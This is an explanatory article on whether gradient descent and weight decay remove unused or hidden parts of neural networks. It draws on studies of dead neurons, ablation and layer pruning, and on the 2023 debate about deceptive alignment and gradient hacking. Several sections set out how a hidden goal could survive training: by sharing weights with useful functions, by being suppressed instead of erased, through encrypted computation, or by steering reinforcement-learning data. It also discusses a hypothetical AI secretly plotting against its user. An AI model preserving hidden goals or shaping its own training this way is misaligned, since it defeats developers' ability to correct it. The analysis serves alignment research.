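# Does gradient descent remove hidden or unused parts of a neural network?

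## What training does to a network's weights, and what "unused" can mean

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output using a very large number of simple calculations. The adjustable numbers in those calculations are its weights. They start at random values, and a procedure called gradient descent changes them in small steps until the outputs fit the training examples. Large language models have billions of weights, and no one can say what most of them do in a trained model. Some might do nothing or carry out a function unrelated to the task. Researchers disagree about whether gradient descent would remove such parts.

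One side argues that training adjusts every weight, so nothing can stay idle. The other side points to functions that share neurons with useful ones, or that are rarely used during training. The dispute often mixes three questions: whether networks contain idle parts, whether training removes them, and whether a given function occupies a separable part of the network.

The answers matter to people who worry that a model could carry a function its training objective does not require. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical case it calls deceptive alignment, in which a network has learned an objective different from the one in training and scores well in training only because a poor score would lead to its modification. If gradient descent removed everything that does not help with the task,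 such an objective would be less likely to persist. But the paper also warns that a "mesa-optimizer", its term for a network that has itself learned to search for outputs that score well on some objective, is not a subsystem or subagent inside the network. If so, even a proof that networks have no idle parts would not resolve the worry, because the unwanted objective could use the same weights as the useful work.

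### One step of gradient descent

A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative sums to zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. For a language model it is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next. Each weight has a derivative, the rate at which the loss changes when that weight alone moves slightly, and the list of all these derivatives is the gradient. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. Most training also includes weight decay, a rule that shrinks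 every weight slightly at each step. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, write the two together in a form equivalent to this:

new w = w − η·g − η·λ·w

Here w is the weight, g is its derivative on the current batch of examples, η is the learning rate (the size of the step) and λ is the strength of the decay.

Backpropagation is the algorithm that supplies g. The course notes *Backpropagation* describe it as computing the gradient for "each and every parameter". A forward pass first works out the output of every layer. A backward pass then carries an error signal from the loss towards the input, one layer at a time, and reuses at each layer what it computed for the layer above. For a single weight the result is a product of two numbers:

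g = (the number that the weight multiplies) × (the error signal at the neuron it feeds)

A weight of 0.5 with an incoming number of 2 and an error signal of 0.3 has a derivative of 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no decay, the new weight is 0.44. If the incoming number is 0 instead, the derivative is 0 and the weight stays at 0.5. The same happens if the error signal is 0, and a ReLU makes the error signal 0 whenever the neuron's sum is negative. So backpropagation computes a derivative for every weight at every step, but not every weight necessarily moves.

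A zero derivative also doesn't mean that a weight is useless. When training reaches a point where no small change lowers the loss, the average derivative is zero for every weight, including those the network needs. A derivative describes how the loss changes when one weight moves slightly and the others stay fixed. Hubinger and colleagues make the related point that a local method adjusts each parameter conditional on the others. Gradient descent never tests whether a whole part is needed by comparing the network with a copy that lacks it.

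### What happens to a weight that gets no gradient

Weight decay shrinks useful and useless weights alike. A useful weight settles where decay and the loss gradient cancel, because shrinking it further would raise the loss. If the derivative of the loss with respect to a weight is always zero, no gradient opposes the decay, and the weight keeps shrinking toward zero.

Large models mostly use a more elaborate update. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes one version, AdamW, as the default in many current software frameworks. AdamW divides a running average of each derivative by a running measure of its size, so a small but steady derivative can move a weight about as fast as a large one. A derivative that has been exactly zero throughout still produces no movement. The decay term is not rescaled this way, so it shrinks all weights at the same rate, as *Decoupled Weight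 Decay Regularization* (2017) explains.

A language model's token table provides an unusually clean natural experiment on weights of this kind. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up each one in a table that has one row of weights per token. If a token never occurs in the training text, its row gets a derivative of exactly zero at every step. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, pointed out that such rows should drift towards zero under weight decay and otherwise keep their starting values. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, checked the arithmetic on OLMoE, an open language model with public training data. With a peak learning rate of 0.0004 and λ = 0.1, an untouched weight loses at most 0.004% of its value per step, and at that rate it halves in about 17,000 steps.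 Over the full run, decay should shrink it to roughly e⁻²⁶ of its starting value. Of the 251 near-zero rows in the finished model, 250 had lengths between 3.2 and 3.5 trillionths, which fits this estimate. None of the 251 tokens appeared in a sample of 364 million tokens, a small part of the training data.

Whether weight decay shrinks unused rows to near zero depends on design choices unrelated to the rows' usefulness. Some models use one table both to look up incoming tokens and to score possible next tokens, and the scoring sends a gradient to every row at every step. Liu and colleagues found no near-zero rows for usable tokens in any of 101 such models, but found them in 67 of the 190 models with separate tables. The developers of OLMo 2, a related model, prevented the shrinkage by exempting the table from weight decay. Training therefore removes these unused weights under one common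 recipe but not under another. Engineers use weight decay for reasons other than removing unused weights. D'Angelo and colleagues argue that in language models it mainly changes the effective learning rate, which lowers the training loss and keeps training stable.

### Four senses of "unused"

In the strict sense, an idle part is a set of weights or neurons that can be removed without changing the training loss. People also call several other things "unused."

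The simplest case is a neuron that never fires. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) defines a dead neuron as one that becomes inactive during training, with an output of zero on the entire training set, and stays inactive. In practice, researchers check a large sample. With a ReLU, no error signal gets through a dead neuron to its incoming weights, and its outgoing weights multiply zero, so the loss gives neither set a gradient. Earlier layers keep changing, however, and may bring the neuron's sum above zero again. The summary in a lecture by Farhadi and Pratt (2026), in *Activation Functions & Normalization Layers*, "will never activate => never update", is therefore slightly too strong. According to the lecture, GeLU, a smoother function common in language models, avoids dead neurons.

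A part may instead fire and have no effect on the loss. Suppose two neurons feed the same place with outgoing weights of +1 and −1. When both rise by the same amount, their contributions cancel and nothing later in the network changes. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call such a pattern of activity causally disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but no change along it can alter the output. They distinguish it from a dormant pattern, which could alter the output but ordinarily does not vary in a way that would. Someone who only records activity will mistake a disconnected pattern for a working part.

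Other parts matter only on inputs that are rare in training or absent from it. If the inputs are absent, the part is idle by the strict definition but may still have large effects once the model is in use. For example, Land and Bartolo report that unseen tokens, whose rows are idle in this sense, typically make up 0.1% to 1% of a model's vocabulary and can set off garbled or unwanted output when they appear. If the inputs are merely rare, the part is not idle, but it contributes to the average gradient only in proportion to their share of the data. A part can also look unused because the test text doesn't activate it. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) report in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* that one of the attention heads in Meta's Llama 2, which carry information from one position in the text to another, is active on computer code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia articles.

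Finally, two parts may duplicate each other, so the network can lose either one but not both. Each looks dispensable on its own, even though both may be active and receive gradient. In other cases one copy may be a backup. Makelov and colleagues cite earlier work on backup components, which are normally dormant and become active when another component fails.

### Four senses of "removal"

"Removal" is just as loose. If someone reports that training removed a function, at least four different things may have happened inside the network:

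- Erasure: the weights went to zero, as in the table rows above. Nothing is left to recover.
- Reuse: the weights changed and now do something else. They may be as large as before, so a count of non-zero weights would miss the loss of the old function.
- Disconnection: the part still computes what it did, but its result no longer affects the output. The loss then sends no error signal back to it, and apart from decay and changes in earlier layers the part stays as it was. A small change in the weights that lead out of it could connect it again.
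- Suppression: the machinery is intact and connected, and some other part of the network blocks or cancels its effect on ordinary inputs. An unusual input, or a little more training, might bring the behaviour back.

All four can look the same from the outside, because the behaviour has stopped. The difference that matters for safety is that erasure and reuse would both remove an unwanted function, while disconnection and suppression leave it in the weights. The loss by itself does not favour erasure or reuse, because it depends only on the network's outputs on the training data, which can be the same in all four cases. Weight decay does act directly on the network's internals, but Hubinger and colleagues call selection of that sort "usually very coarse".

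### Ablation, the standard test

To find out what a part does, researchers usually ablate it, which means switching it off and seeing what changes. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define a component's importance as the gap in performance between the full model and the same model with only that component ablated. The ablated component still has to output something, and the choice of output matters a good deal. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, mean ablation uses the component's average output, and resample ablation uses its output on another, randomly chosen input.

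All of these delete the information that the component carried about the current input. The replacement value may also give later layers false information or push them into a state that never arose in training, which Li and Janson call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant replacement value that increases the loss least. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, the best constant increased the loss only 11.1% as much as zero ablation did, and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. This suggests that on this task, most of a component's apparent importance under zero or mean ablation comes from spoofing, so a component that looks vital under zero ablation may actually do very little.

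Ablation can also make a part that was in use appear unused, if a backup takes over. The result holds only for the inputs tested. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) reports that Guo's team zeroed individual heads in Llama 2 and found that the effect on the loss could depend on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub. A null result therefore supports only the claim that the network did not need this part on these inputs while the other parts were in place. It can't establish that the part is idle on every input, and the test could miss a function that is active only on rare inputs.

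If ablating a part damages a task, the task depends on that part, but the part may also serve many other tasks. Even single neurons often serve several functions. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on five language models and six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. For each task they identified a circuit, a set of connected components that carry out the computation, then ablated it and tested the model on that task and the others. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, ablating a task's own circuit reduced its accuracy only slightly more than ablating other tasks' circuits, by an average of 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. When the circuits consisted of individual neurons, ablating a task's own circuit reduced its accuracy far more than ablating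 another task's. But these circuits varied from one example to the next. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any single example.

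## The 2023 dispute over whether a network has spare neurons

In 2023, people who write about AI safety argued on web forums over whether a trained language model could contain a hidden goal. They imagined a model that predicts text well almost all the time but also contains machinery for pursuing another goal, which only rarely affects its output. Those who thought such a model possible pointed out that rare interference produces a very small gradient. Training would then be unlikely to remove the machinery except to free its neurons for other uses, and a large network has many spare neurons.

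Their opponents denied that any neurons are spare in that sense. They argued that gradient descent can improve every part of the network at once, so it should not be expected to leave a region unused. When critics suggested that the same neurons might serve both the useful function and the unwanted one, the opponents replied that the distinction between the two functions exists only in an observer's description, and that gradient descent adjusts the weights involved in both.

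Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose made a related claim later that year in their essay "AI is easy to control". *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023) quotes their example of an AI that secretly plans to kill its user. Pope and Belrose expect gradient descent to make such planning less likely, because the circuitry behind it "can be dismantled and reconfigured into circuits that directly improve performance".

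One claim is that training breaks up parts of the model that make its predictions worse, and another is that training takes over parts that don't affect them. The evidence for the first claim is much better.

### Five properties of gradient descent

The most detailed defence of the argument concerned gradient hacking, a hypothetical in which a sub-network steers the gradients of the larger network so that training preserves the sub-network's own goal. The defence relies on five properties of gradient descent:

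- It updates all the weights simultaneously, each according to its own derivative. A sub-network therefore can't shield its inputs, its outputs or its internal workings, so long as small changes in them affect the loss.
- It moves in the direction of steepest descent. A genetic algorithm keeps random changes that happen to help, so it can carry useless baggage along for a long time as long as the whole improves. Gradient descent adjusts each weight in proportion to that weight's effect.
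- It keeps no accounts over time. A part that lowered the loss earlier in training gets no credit for it now, and it can't raise the loss today in exchange for lowering it later.
- It uses only first derivatives, which ignore how changes to different weights interact. Suppose a sub-network had a tripwire, so that altering one piece of it would ruin the model's performance. Gradient descent would alter the piece anyway and repair the damage in later steps.
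- The derivative describes an infinitesimal change, however large the actual step is. A cliff in the loss just beyond the current weights has no influence on the direction of the step.

If a sub-network H makes another part of the network, X, give wrong answers, the same gradient step changes H's internal computation, its inputs and its connection to X. It also makes X less sensitive to H and reduces X's influence on the output. On this view, gradient descent leaves no slack because it changes every weight that could improve the result, each in the direction that helps most.

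Failed attempts to build a counterexample give this some support. EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* summarises a long discussion in which members of the research group tried to construct a gradient hacker by hand in a real model. They found neither a good example nor a proof that none exists. This is weak evidence about hidden functions in general, because a gradient hacker has to steer its own training, and a hidden function could survive without doing that.

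The last two properties also have a drawback. Because gradient descent ignores interactions, it can't be blackmailed, but it also misses improvements that require several changes at once when each change alone makes things worse. Removing an unwanted function from a group of useful neurons could easily be such an improvement.

### The argument applied to one neuron

The smallest case that shows all this is a single neuron added to a network that already does something:

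output = r(x) + v·ReLU(w·x + b)

The neuron has inputs x, incoming weights w, a constant b called the bias, and an outgoing weight v. Its activity is h = ReLU(w·x + b), and the rest of the network contributes r(x) to the output. The error signal e is the rate at which the loss rises as the output rises, so a positive e means the output is too high.

As before, each derivative is the number that the weight multiplies times the error signal at the place it feeds. For v these are h and e. For w they are x and e·v, because the error signal reaches the neuron through v. The two derivatives are therefore

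derivative for v = e·h

derivative for w = e·v·x when the neuron fires, and 0 when it doesn't

The bias follows the same rule as w, with x replaced by 1. Training averages all of these over the examples in a batch.

In this example, a neuron that makes the output worse has one input, x = 2, with w = 0.5, b = 0 and v = 1, so it contributes 1 to the output. The output is 0.4 too high, and with half the squared error as the loss, e is 0.4. The derivatives are 0.4 for v, 0.8 for w and 0.4 for b. After one step with a learning rate of 0.1, v is 0.96, w is 0.42 and b is −0.04. The neuron's contribution drops from 1 to 0.77, mostly because of the changes to w and b. The argument holds here, since the neuron raises the loss and gradient descent weakens it through both its incoming and outgoing weights.

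Even so, gradient descent can correct the error elsewhere too, because the rest of the network receives the same error signal. For a small step, each weight's share of the correction is proportional to the square of its influence on the output. In the example, those squares are 1 for v, 4 for w and 1 for b, which total 6. If the squares for the rest of the network total 594, the rest of the network makes 99% of the correction. The output becomes correct because other neurons cancel the harmful neuron's excess, while the harmful neuron itself hardly changes. Other neurons can do this only on examples where they are also active, but in a large network many usually are. The harmful neuron is therefore suppressed, but its original function is still in the weights.

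An idle neuron, which fires but contributes nothing to the output, behaves differently. Suppose the input and incoming weight are the same as before, but v is 0. If the output is 0.4 too low, e is −0.4. The derivative for w is zero because v is one of its factors. The derivative for v is −0.4, and one step raises v to 0.04. The error is now −0.36, and at the next step the derivative for w is about −0.03. Within two steps, the neuron is contributing to the output and its incoming weights have begun to adjust to reduce the error.

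| State of the neuron | Derivative for v | Derivative for w | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never fires | 0 | 0 | Only weight decay moves it, unless earlier layers change its inputs |
| It fires, v = 0, and its activity tracks the remaining error | not 0 | 0 at first | Training recruits it |
| It fires, v = 0, and its activity is unrelated to the remaining error | 0 on average | 0 | It stays idle until chance moves v or w |
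| It fires and contributes, but e is 0 whenever it does | 0 | 0 | Only weight decay moves it |
| It fires and raises the loss | usually not 0 | usually not 0 | Training weakens it or cancels its effect |

In the third row, v rarely stays at exactly zero because batches differ. Once v is nonzero, w receives a gradient and can turn towards inputs that track the error, which in turn gives v a steadier gradient. Weight decay counteracts this by shrinking both v and w. For a neuron with no bias and small weights under plain gradient descent, suppose that v and the length of w are both s, and let c measure how closely the neuron's activity, per unit of w, tracks the error. The gradient then raises s by η·c·s per step, and decay lowers it by η·λ·s. The neuron grows if c is larger than λ and shrinks towards zero otherwise. Weight decay can therefore keep a neuron idle even when using it would lower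 the loss slightly.

### Parts that leave the loss unchanged

Suppose part of a network computes something elaborate that doesn't affect the predictions on any training example. Every derivative of the loss that could weaken that part is then zero. The loss has no penalty for occupying neurons, so gradient descent doesn't remove the part merely because it occupies some. Apart from weight decay, only the recruitment of its neurons for other computations could break it up.

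Recruitment is a more serious threat to such a part than the one-neuron case suggests. A neuron in a language model writes its output into a long list of numbers that all later layers read, with a separate outgoing weight for each number. Its activity may track the error in only a few of those places. Once even one outgoing weight starts to reduce the error, the incoming weights receive a gradient unrelated to the old function, which may then degrade. A hidden function that runs on ordinary, well-connected neurons is exposed to this throughout training.

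But recruitment doesn't have to destroy anything. If a neuron's present activity already helps with a prediction, later layers can use it with little change to the neuron's incoming weights. The remaining error also shrinks as training goes on, so an idle or neutral neuron that hasn't been recruited by the time the loss flattens out may well stay that way.

Pope and Belrose claim that training would reconfigure the circuitry behind a secret plot against the user. If the plotting makes the model's answers worse during training, the gradient pushes against it. If the plot affects nothing until some later opportunity, it produces no error signal, and their claim then depends on whether training would recruit the neurons in that circuitry for something more useful. But those neurons may already be useful. Internet text is full of people who scheme, bargain and play chess, and to predict such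 text well, a model may need circuitry that can represent a plan. In that case, training would tend to preserve the neurons.

Byrnes objects to the plot example for a different reason. A person can harbour a secret desire for years without acting on it, and millions of other thoughts don't necessarily overwrite it, so the argument must fail somewhere for human brains. Byrnes guesses that it fails because of how brains learn what to want. He thinks they mainly use something like temporal-difference learning, which nudges a prediction of future reward towards the reward and predictions that come next. He considers this much cruder than gradient descent.

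Defenders of the argument ask why anyone should expect the human reward system to overwrite every secret desire, and how anyone knows that it isn't gradually weakening them. They also say the argument applies to any system whose developers can compute a gradient and use it to change the weights directly, not only to language models.

Byrnes intends his comparison for a hypothetical AI built more like a brain. He takes no side on systems trained like current language models and finds both the optimistic and the pessimistic accounts plausible. But the one-neuron case suggests that the comparison may also apply to those systems, for a different reason than the one he gives. A desire that never affects behaviour produces no error for the learning method to correct, however precise that method is.

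### How fast decay and rare errors act

Weight decay does shrink weights that don't affect the loss. With a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁴ and a decay strength of 0.1, each step shrinks such a weight by 3×10⁻⁵ of its value. It halves in ln 2 / (3×10⁻⁵), or about 23,100 steps, and after 100,000 steps 5% of it is left. Most training runs lower the learning rate over time, which also slows the decay. If the rate falls linearly to zero over those 100,000 steps, 22% is left. A neuron's contribution shrinks faster than a single weight because it is a product of incoming and outgoing weights that shrink together. If the bias is zero and the learning rate is constant, the contribution halves in about 11,550 steps.

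So weight decay will mostly erase a function that has its own weights and gets no gradient, if the run is long enough and the decay applies to those weights. The same process shrank the values in the unused rows of OLMoE's token table to trillionths.

Gradient descent does act on a behaviour that appears occasionally during training, but its effect can be much smaller than that of weight decay. Suppose the behaviour appears in one sequence in a million and raises the loss each time. Its average gradient is then a million times smaller than the gradient on a sequence where it appears. With batches of 1,000 sequences, it appears about once every 1,000 steps, or 23 times in the period weight decay takes to halve a weight that receives no gradient. If the derivative on each of those sequences is 1, plain gradient descent moves the weight by a total of about seven millionths in that period. A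 typical weight might be 0.05, and weight decay would reduce it by 0.025 over the same period.

Decay therefore accounts for nearly all of the removal of weights that serve only the rare behaviour, and the error signal for almost none. Plain gradient descent with this much decay would remove a model's useful rare knowledge as well as its rare harmful behaviour. A function needs an average derivative of 0.005 to hold a weight at 0.05 against decay, so a function used once in a million sequences would need a derivative of 5,000 each time.

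Large models use AdamW, which changes the result considerably. AdamW is based on Adam, which divides a running average of each weight's derivative by the square root of a running average of the derivative's square. With the standard settings, the first average covers about 10 steps and the second about 1,000. If a weight has a derivative only when the rare behaviour appears, the average square is small too, so the division cancels out the smallness of the derivative. Each appearance then moves the weight by a total of about 25 times the learning rate, or 0.0076. Twenty-three appearances can move it by 0.17, enough to reverse the sign of a weight of 0.05. Many recipes for language models average the squares over only about 20 steps, and then each appearance moves the weight by about 0.002. Both estimates assume that the derivative is much larger than a tiny constant Adam adds to the denominator,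 which may not hold for very faint signals.

The benefit disappears when the weight is also used for common behaviour. Ordinary examples then determine the average squared derivative, and the rare error's contribution is small compared with theirs. Suppose every sequence gives the weight a derivative of about the same size, with random signs. Averaging 1,000 of them leaves noise of about 1/32 of that size, while the rare sequence contributes 1/1,000. One appearance of the rare behaviour moves the weight by roughly 0.00001, about 800 times less than it would move a weight used only for the rare behaviour. Adam can therefore quickly correct a rare unwanted function that has its own weights, but it barely changes one that shares its weights with a common function.

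### When the unwanted function shares its weights

A neuron with two inputs shows how sharing protects a function. Each input is either 0 or 1, the outgoing weight is fixed at 1, and there is no bias:

output = ReLU(w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂)

Each training example contains one of the two inputs, with equal frequency, and the right answer is always 1. Training sets both weights to 1, so the output is 2 when both inputs are present. If the right answer in that case is 0, the excess represents an unwanted behaviour. Neither weight is used only for that behaviour, because the network needs both to answer the training examples correctly.

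Weight decay can't selectively reduce the unwanted output either. With a decay strength of 0.1, the weights settle at 0.83 instead of 1, which reduces the unwanted output from 2 to 1.67 and the useful output by the same proportion.

If the double input appears once in a million training examples, labelled with the correct answer, and there is no decay, the unwanted output is 1.999992 at the exact minimum of the loss. Any larger correction would increase the loss on the common examples by more than it reduced the loss on the rare one. Critics in 2023 stressed that training stops after a finite time and may not yet have removed a rare behaviour. In this example, even unlimited training wouldn't remove it, because the neuron can't separate the two functions.

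A spare neuron could separate them by computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is positive only when both inputs are present. An outgoing weight of −2 would then cancel the unwanted output and leave the useful outputs unchanged. So spare capacity, which critics had named as a place where a hidden function might survive, can also help training correct one. But under plain gradient descent with the learning rate used above, and with everything else held fixed, the new outgoing weight would need about 2.3 billion steps to cancel half of the unwanted output. With decay, the weight never gets beyond −0.00002. AdamW does better, but decay between appearances undoes much of the progress made at each one, and the weight stalls at about −0.25. Even a successful correction would be another case of suppression, because the original neuron would still compute the sum that caused the unwanted output.

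Sharing weights is risky for the unwanted function too. If later training data changes the right answer for the first input from 1 to 0, training moves w₁ to 0, and the output for the double input drops from 2 to 1, even though the data included no example of the double input. If the right answer had changed to 2 instead, the unwanted output would have risen to 3. Training repairs the useful function after each disturbance because errors in it raise the loss, but nothing repairs the unwanted one. Over long further training on changing data, the unwanted function can therefore wear away by accident, as useful skills also do when researchers train a network on a new task and leave out the old one. Experiments with deliberately planted backdoors address how much this happens in practice.

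The most extreme example in the 2023 exchange used homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. In the example, a network's weights implement a simple computer that runs a program in encrypted form. The program does a useful task and also something unwanted. Any small change to the weights turns the whole calculation into nonsense, so no small step removes the unwanted part and keeps the useful one. Because weights are continuous and encryption needs exact bits, the example also requires noise and a penalty on large values to make each neuron store a single bit reliably.

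Nobody in the exchange expected training to produce such a network. The example only proves that a network could exist in which gradient descent can't separate the two functions. One objection to this was that the network might learn to memorise corrections for the cases where the encrypted program goes wrong, so the arrangement might not be a true local minimum. The critic's opponent conceded that an unwanted goal might persist if it came to exist, but not that training would create one.

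The two sides then disagree about where the unwanted goal would come from. Defenders of the argument say that gradient descent builds only what improves the loss as it is being built, and that anything else has to arise by chance. They think a goal, the machinery to pursue it and a rule for when to reveal it are too much to arise that way. Critics answer that less would have to arise by chance, because if a model already contains machinery for predicting what a goal-directed person would write, the only addition needed is a switch that turns the machinery on when it should be off. Switches do misfire in trained networks. Ordinary image classifiers, for example, give wrong answers on adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice, though nobody trains them to have this weakness. This makes an occasional misfire quite plausible, but it doesn't show that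 a coherent plan would follow, and the critics had no example of that.

Another proposal gives the computation no fixed location. Suppose a model learns to work as an interpreter, a program that reads instructions written in some internal language and carries them out one after another, with each layer handling the next instruction. One instruction might check whether the model is still in training. Different layers would run that check depending on the input, and all of them would have other work to do, so there would be no separate set of weights for decay to shrink. But the instruction itself has to be stored somewhere, and the proposal works only if the weights that store it also do other work. Otherwise, decay would shrink them.

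### Where real training departs from the ideal

The five properties describe an idealised gradient descent, and the argument based on them includes several exceptions. One is gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient to keep training stable. With clipping, a sub-network with very large weights could take many steps to shrink. Adam has a similar effect, since a typical step moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate. At 3×10⁻⁴ per step, the gradient needs about 33,000 steps to bring a weight of 10 down to zero. Weight decay removes a fixed proportion of the weight at each step, so it roughly doubles the speed at the start and matters less as the weight shrinks.

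Flat regions of the loss are probably a more important exception. In a direction where the loss has curvature k, plain gradient descent with learning rate η closes a fraction η·k of the remaining distance at each step. With k = 0.001 and the same learning rate, closing about two thirds of the distance takes 3.3 million steps. A harmful part in such a region could last for an entire run even though every derivative points towards its removal. Optimisers that account for curvature, as Adam partly does, move faster there. Better optimisers should therefore leave fewer of these parts, as well as training more capable models.

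Averaging over a batch can also protect a part of the network, if some examples push its weights up and others push them down by the same amount. The pushes have to cancel for every weight separately, which they do whenever training settles at a minimum. A neuron that helps on most examples and does harm on a few can therefore stay exactly as it is. Cancellation between examples is much harder to spot than blocked gradients, which engineers can see in advance, or clipping and curvature, which they can measure during a run.

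Finally, the case depends on the assumption that the model's outputs don't influence its future training data. That is true when a model learns to predict a fixed collection of text. In reinforcement learning, where the model's answers are scored, the outputs are the training data. A hidden function could in principle produce outputs that steer training toward preserving it. It could also avoid a bad score by doing nothing, since only behaviour that appears in the sampled answers is scored.

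## Dead neurons, removable layers and prunable weights

In 2023 both sides argued mostly from how gradient descent works, but researchers can also look for idle parts in trained networks. The easiest kind to look for is a neuron that never fires, because its weights get no gradient from the loss while it is inactive.

### Neurons that never fired

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for dead neurons in OPT, a family of language models that Meta released in sizes from 125 million to 66 billion weights. Each layer has attention heads and a feed-forward block, a wide row of neurons that processes one position at a time. OPT's neurons use the ReLU, so each one either outputs exactly zero or fires. The team ran the models on more than 20 million tokens of text, including encyclopedia articles, Reddit comments, medical abstracts, mathematics problems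 and computer code, and counted the feed-forward neurons that never fired.

In some layers in the first half of the 66-billion-weight model, more than 70% of the neurons were dead. Almost every neuron in the second half fired at some point. Larger models had more dead neurons than smaller ones, and their live neurons fired less often.

The team explains this by comparing the number of neurons in a layer with the number of things the layer has to represent. Early layers handle a limited number of shallow patterns, such as particular words, so a large model can reserve a neuron for a single pattern. Later layers handle fine distinctions of meaning, which far outnumber the neurons, so every neuron gets used. The live neurons in the early layers fit this account. The largest model had 5,351 neurons that each responded to between one and five tokens, usually variants of the same word. Such neurons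 covered at most about 1,500 tokens in any one layer but more than 10,000 across the whole network, because different layers mostly covered different tokens.

Some "dead" neurons may respond to a pattern that never appeared in the sample, as Voita and colleagues acknowledge. A neuron that fires on average once in 100 million tokens has about an 82% chance of not firing in a sample of 20 million. In a training run of 100 billion tokens, it would fire about 1,000 times, and gradient descent could adjust it each time. Voita and colleagues also found neurons that fired only at the first few positions of a text, which would have seemed dead in a sample taken only from the middle of documents.

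A later experiment suggests a different cause. Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic activations*, trained models of 1.5 billion weights with either ReLU or SiLU, a smooth function that resembles ReLU but still passes some gradient when a neuron's sum is negative. In the ReLU model, a large fraction of the neurons had incoming weights less than a thousandth of the average size. There were no such neurons when the team trained with SiLU and switched to ReLU only near the end. The task and the number of neurons were the same, so a shortage of things to represent can't explain why the neurons died. More likely, they stopped activating early in training and then received no gradient through ReLU that could reactivate them.

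Lomeli and colleagues attribute their method's better results to the disappearance of dead neurons. But the method also mixes SiLU and ReLU at random during training, and switching from SiLU to ReLU without this mixing was not enough to make the model competitive. Reviving neurons may help, but it's unclear from these results how much.

The tiny weights are what weight decay would leave behind if a neuron died early. It is unclear whether decay alone could have shrunk them that far, because the paper gives two different learning rates. Over the run's roughly 47,000 steps, decay alone would shrink a weight about 1,200-fold at the higher rate and less than sevenfold at the lower one. Either way, a neuron with almost no incoming weight can contain little hidden function. The OPT study recorded only whether neurons fired, so its count doesn't distinguish neurons whose weights had decayed to almost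 nothing from silent neurons with intact weights. Only the intact ones could still carry a function that some unusual input would activate.

### Why the count doesn't carry over to current models

Few current models use plain ReLU. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU, which Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral all use, as the most widely adopted design of its type. A SwiGLU neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one through SiLU and multiplies the result by the other. The output is almost never exactly zero. In the experiment by Lomeli's team, 94.8% of the activation function's outputs were zero with ReLU, and 0.0002% with SiLU. A SwiGLU model would therefore have practically no neurons that always output zero, even if many of its neurons contributed nothing useful.

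Researchers also can't treat a negative sum as "off", as they could with ReLU. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) set only the negative sums to zero in a small group of neurons chosen for their unusual output patterns. The models became much worse at grammar. Doing the same to many more neurons outside the group left grammar largely intact.

Newer studies therefore measure how much of a layer's activity can be removed without much loss of accuracy. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) set the smallest neuron outputs to zero on each input and increased the share until average accuracy on a set of tests fell by 1%. That share was 50% for Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights, 74% for Gemma 3 with 27 billion, and 52% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. It tended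 to rise with model size, as the number of dead neurons did in OPT, but varied considerably between tasks.

These percentages measure how many outputs can be dropped on a given input, not how many neurons are useless. The procedure chooses which outputs to drop separately for each input, so a neuron that is dispensable for one word may be essential for the next. If a model can spare 74% of its outputs at any moment, every neuron could still matter about a quarter of the time. The same applies to the few recent models that output exact zeros. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that about 93% of feed-forward outputs are zero in Nemotron-H, an 8-billion-weight model that uses the square of ReLU. If the firing were spread evenly, each neuron would fire on about 7 tokens in every 100, and none would be dead. Lomeli's team also found that the model that switched late from SiLU to ReLU had 80% zeros, even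 though the near-empty neurons had gone.

### Deleting whole layers

A layer in a language model adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, which all later layers read. If a layer adds little, the next layer receives almost the same input without it. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, used this to decide which layers to remove. For each block of consecutive layers, they measured the angle between the residual stream before and after the block. They deleted the block with the smallest angle, connected the layers on either side, and then trained the model a little more to repair the damage.

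Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, stayed roughly flat as more layers were deleted, then suddenly fell to the level of random guessing. Llama 2 models reached that point after losing 45% to 55% of their layers, Mistral 7B after 35%, Microsoft's Phi-2 after 25% and the Qwen models after 20%. The largest Llama 2 model has 80 layers, so it could lose nearly 40 of them with little effect on its score.

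Most of the removable layers were deep in the network, though the last layer was nearly always needed. The team also tried a cruder method, deleting the deepest layers except the last without measuring any angles. This did much more damage than the first method before the repair, but the two performed about equally well after it. The repair used at most 328 million tokens, which the team takes as a sign that it reconnected the layers on either side of the gap and taught the model little that was new. Because the repair also changed the remaining network, the result shows only that a slightly retrained model can work without these layers, and the original model may still have been using them.

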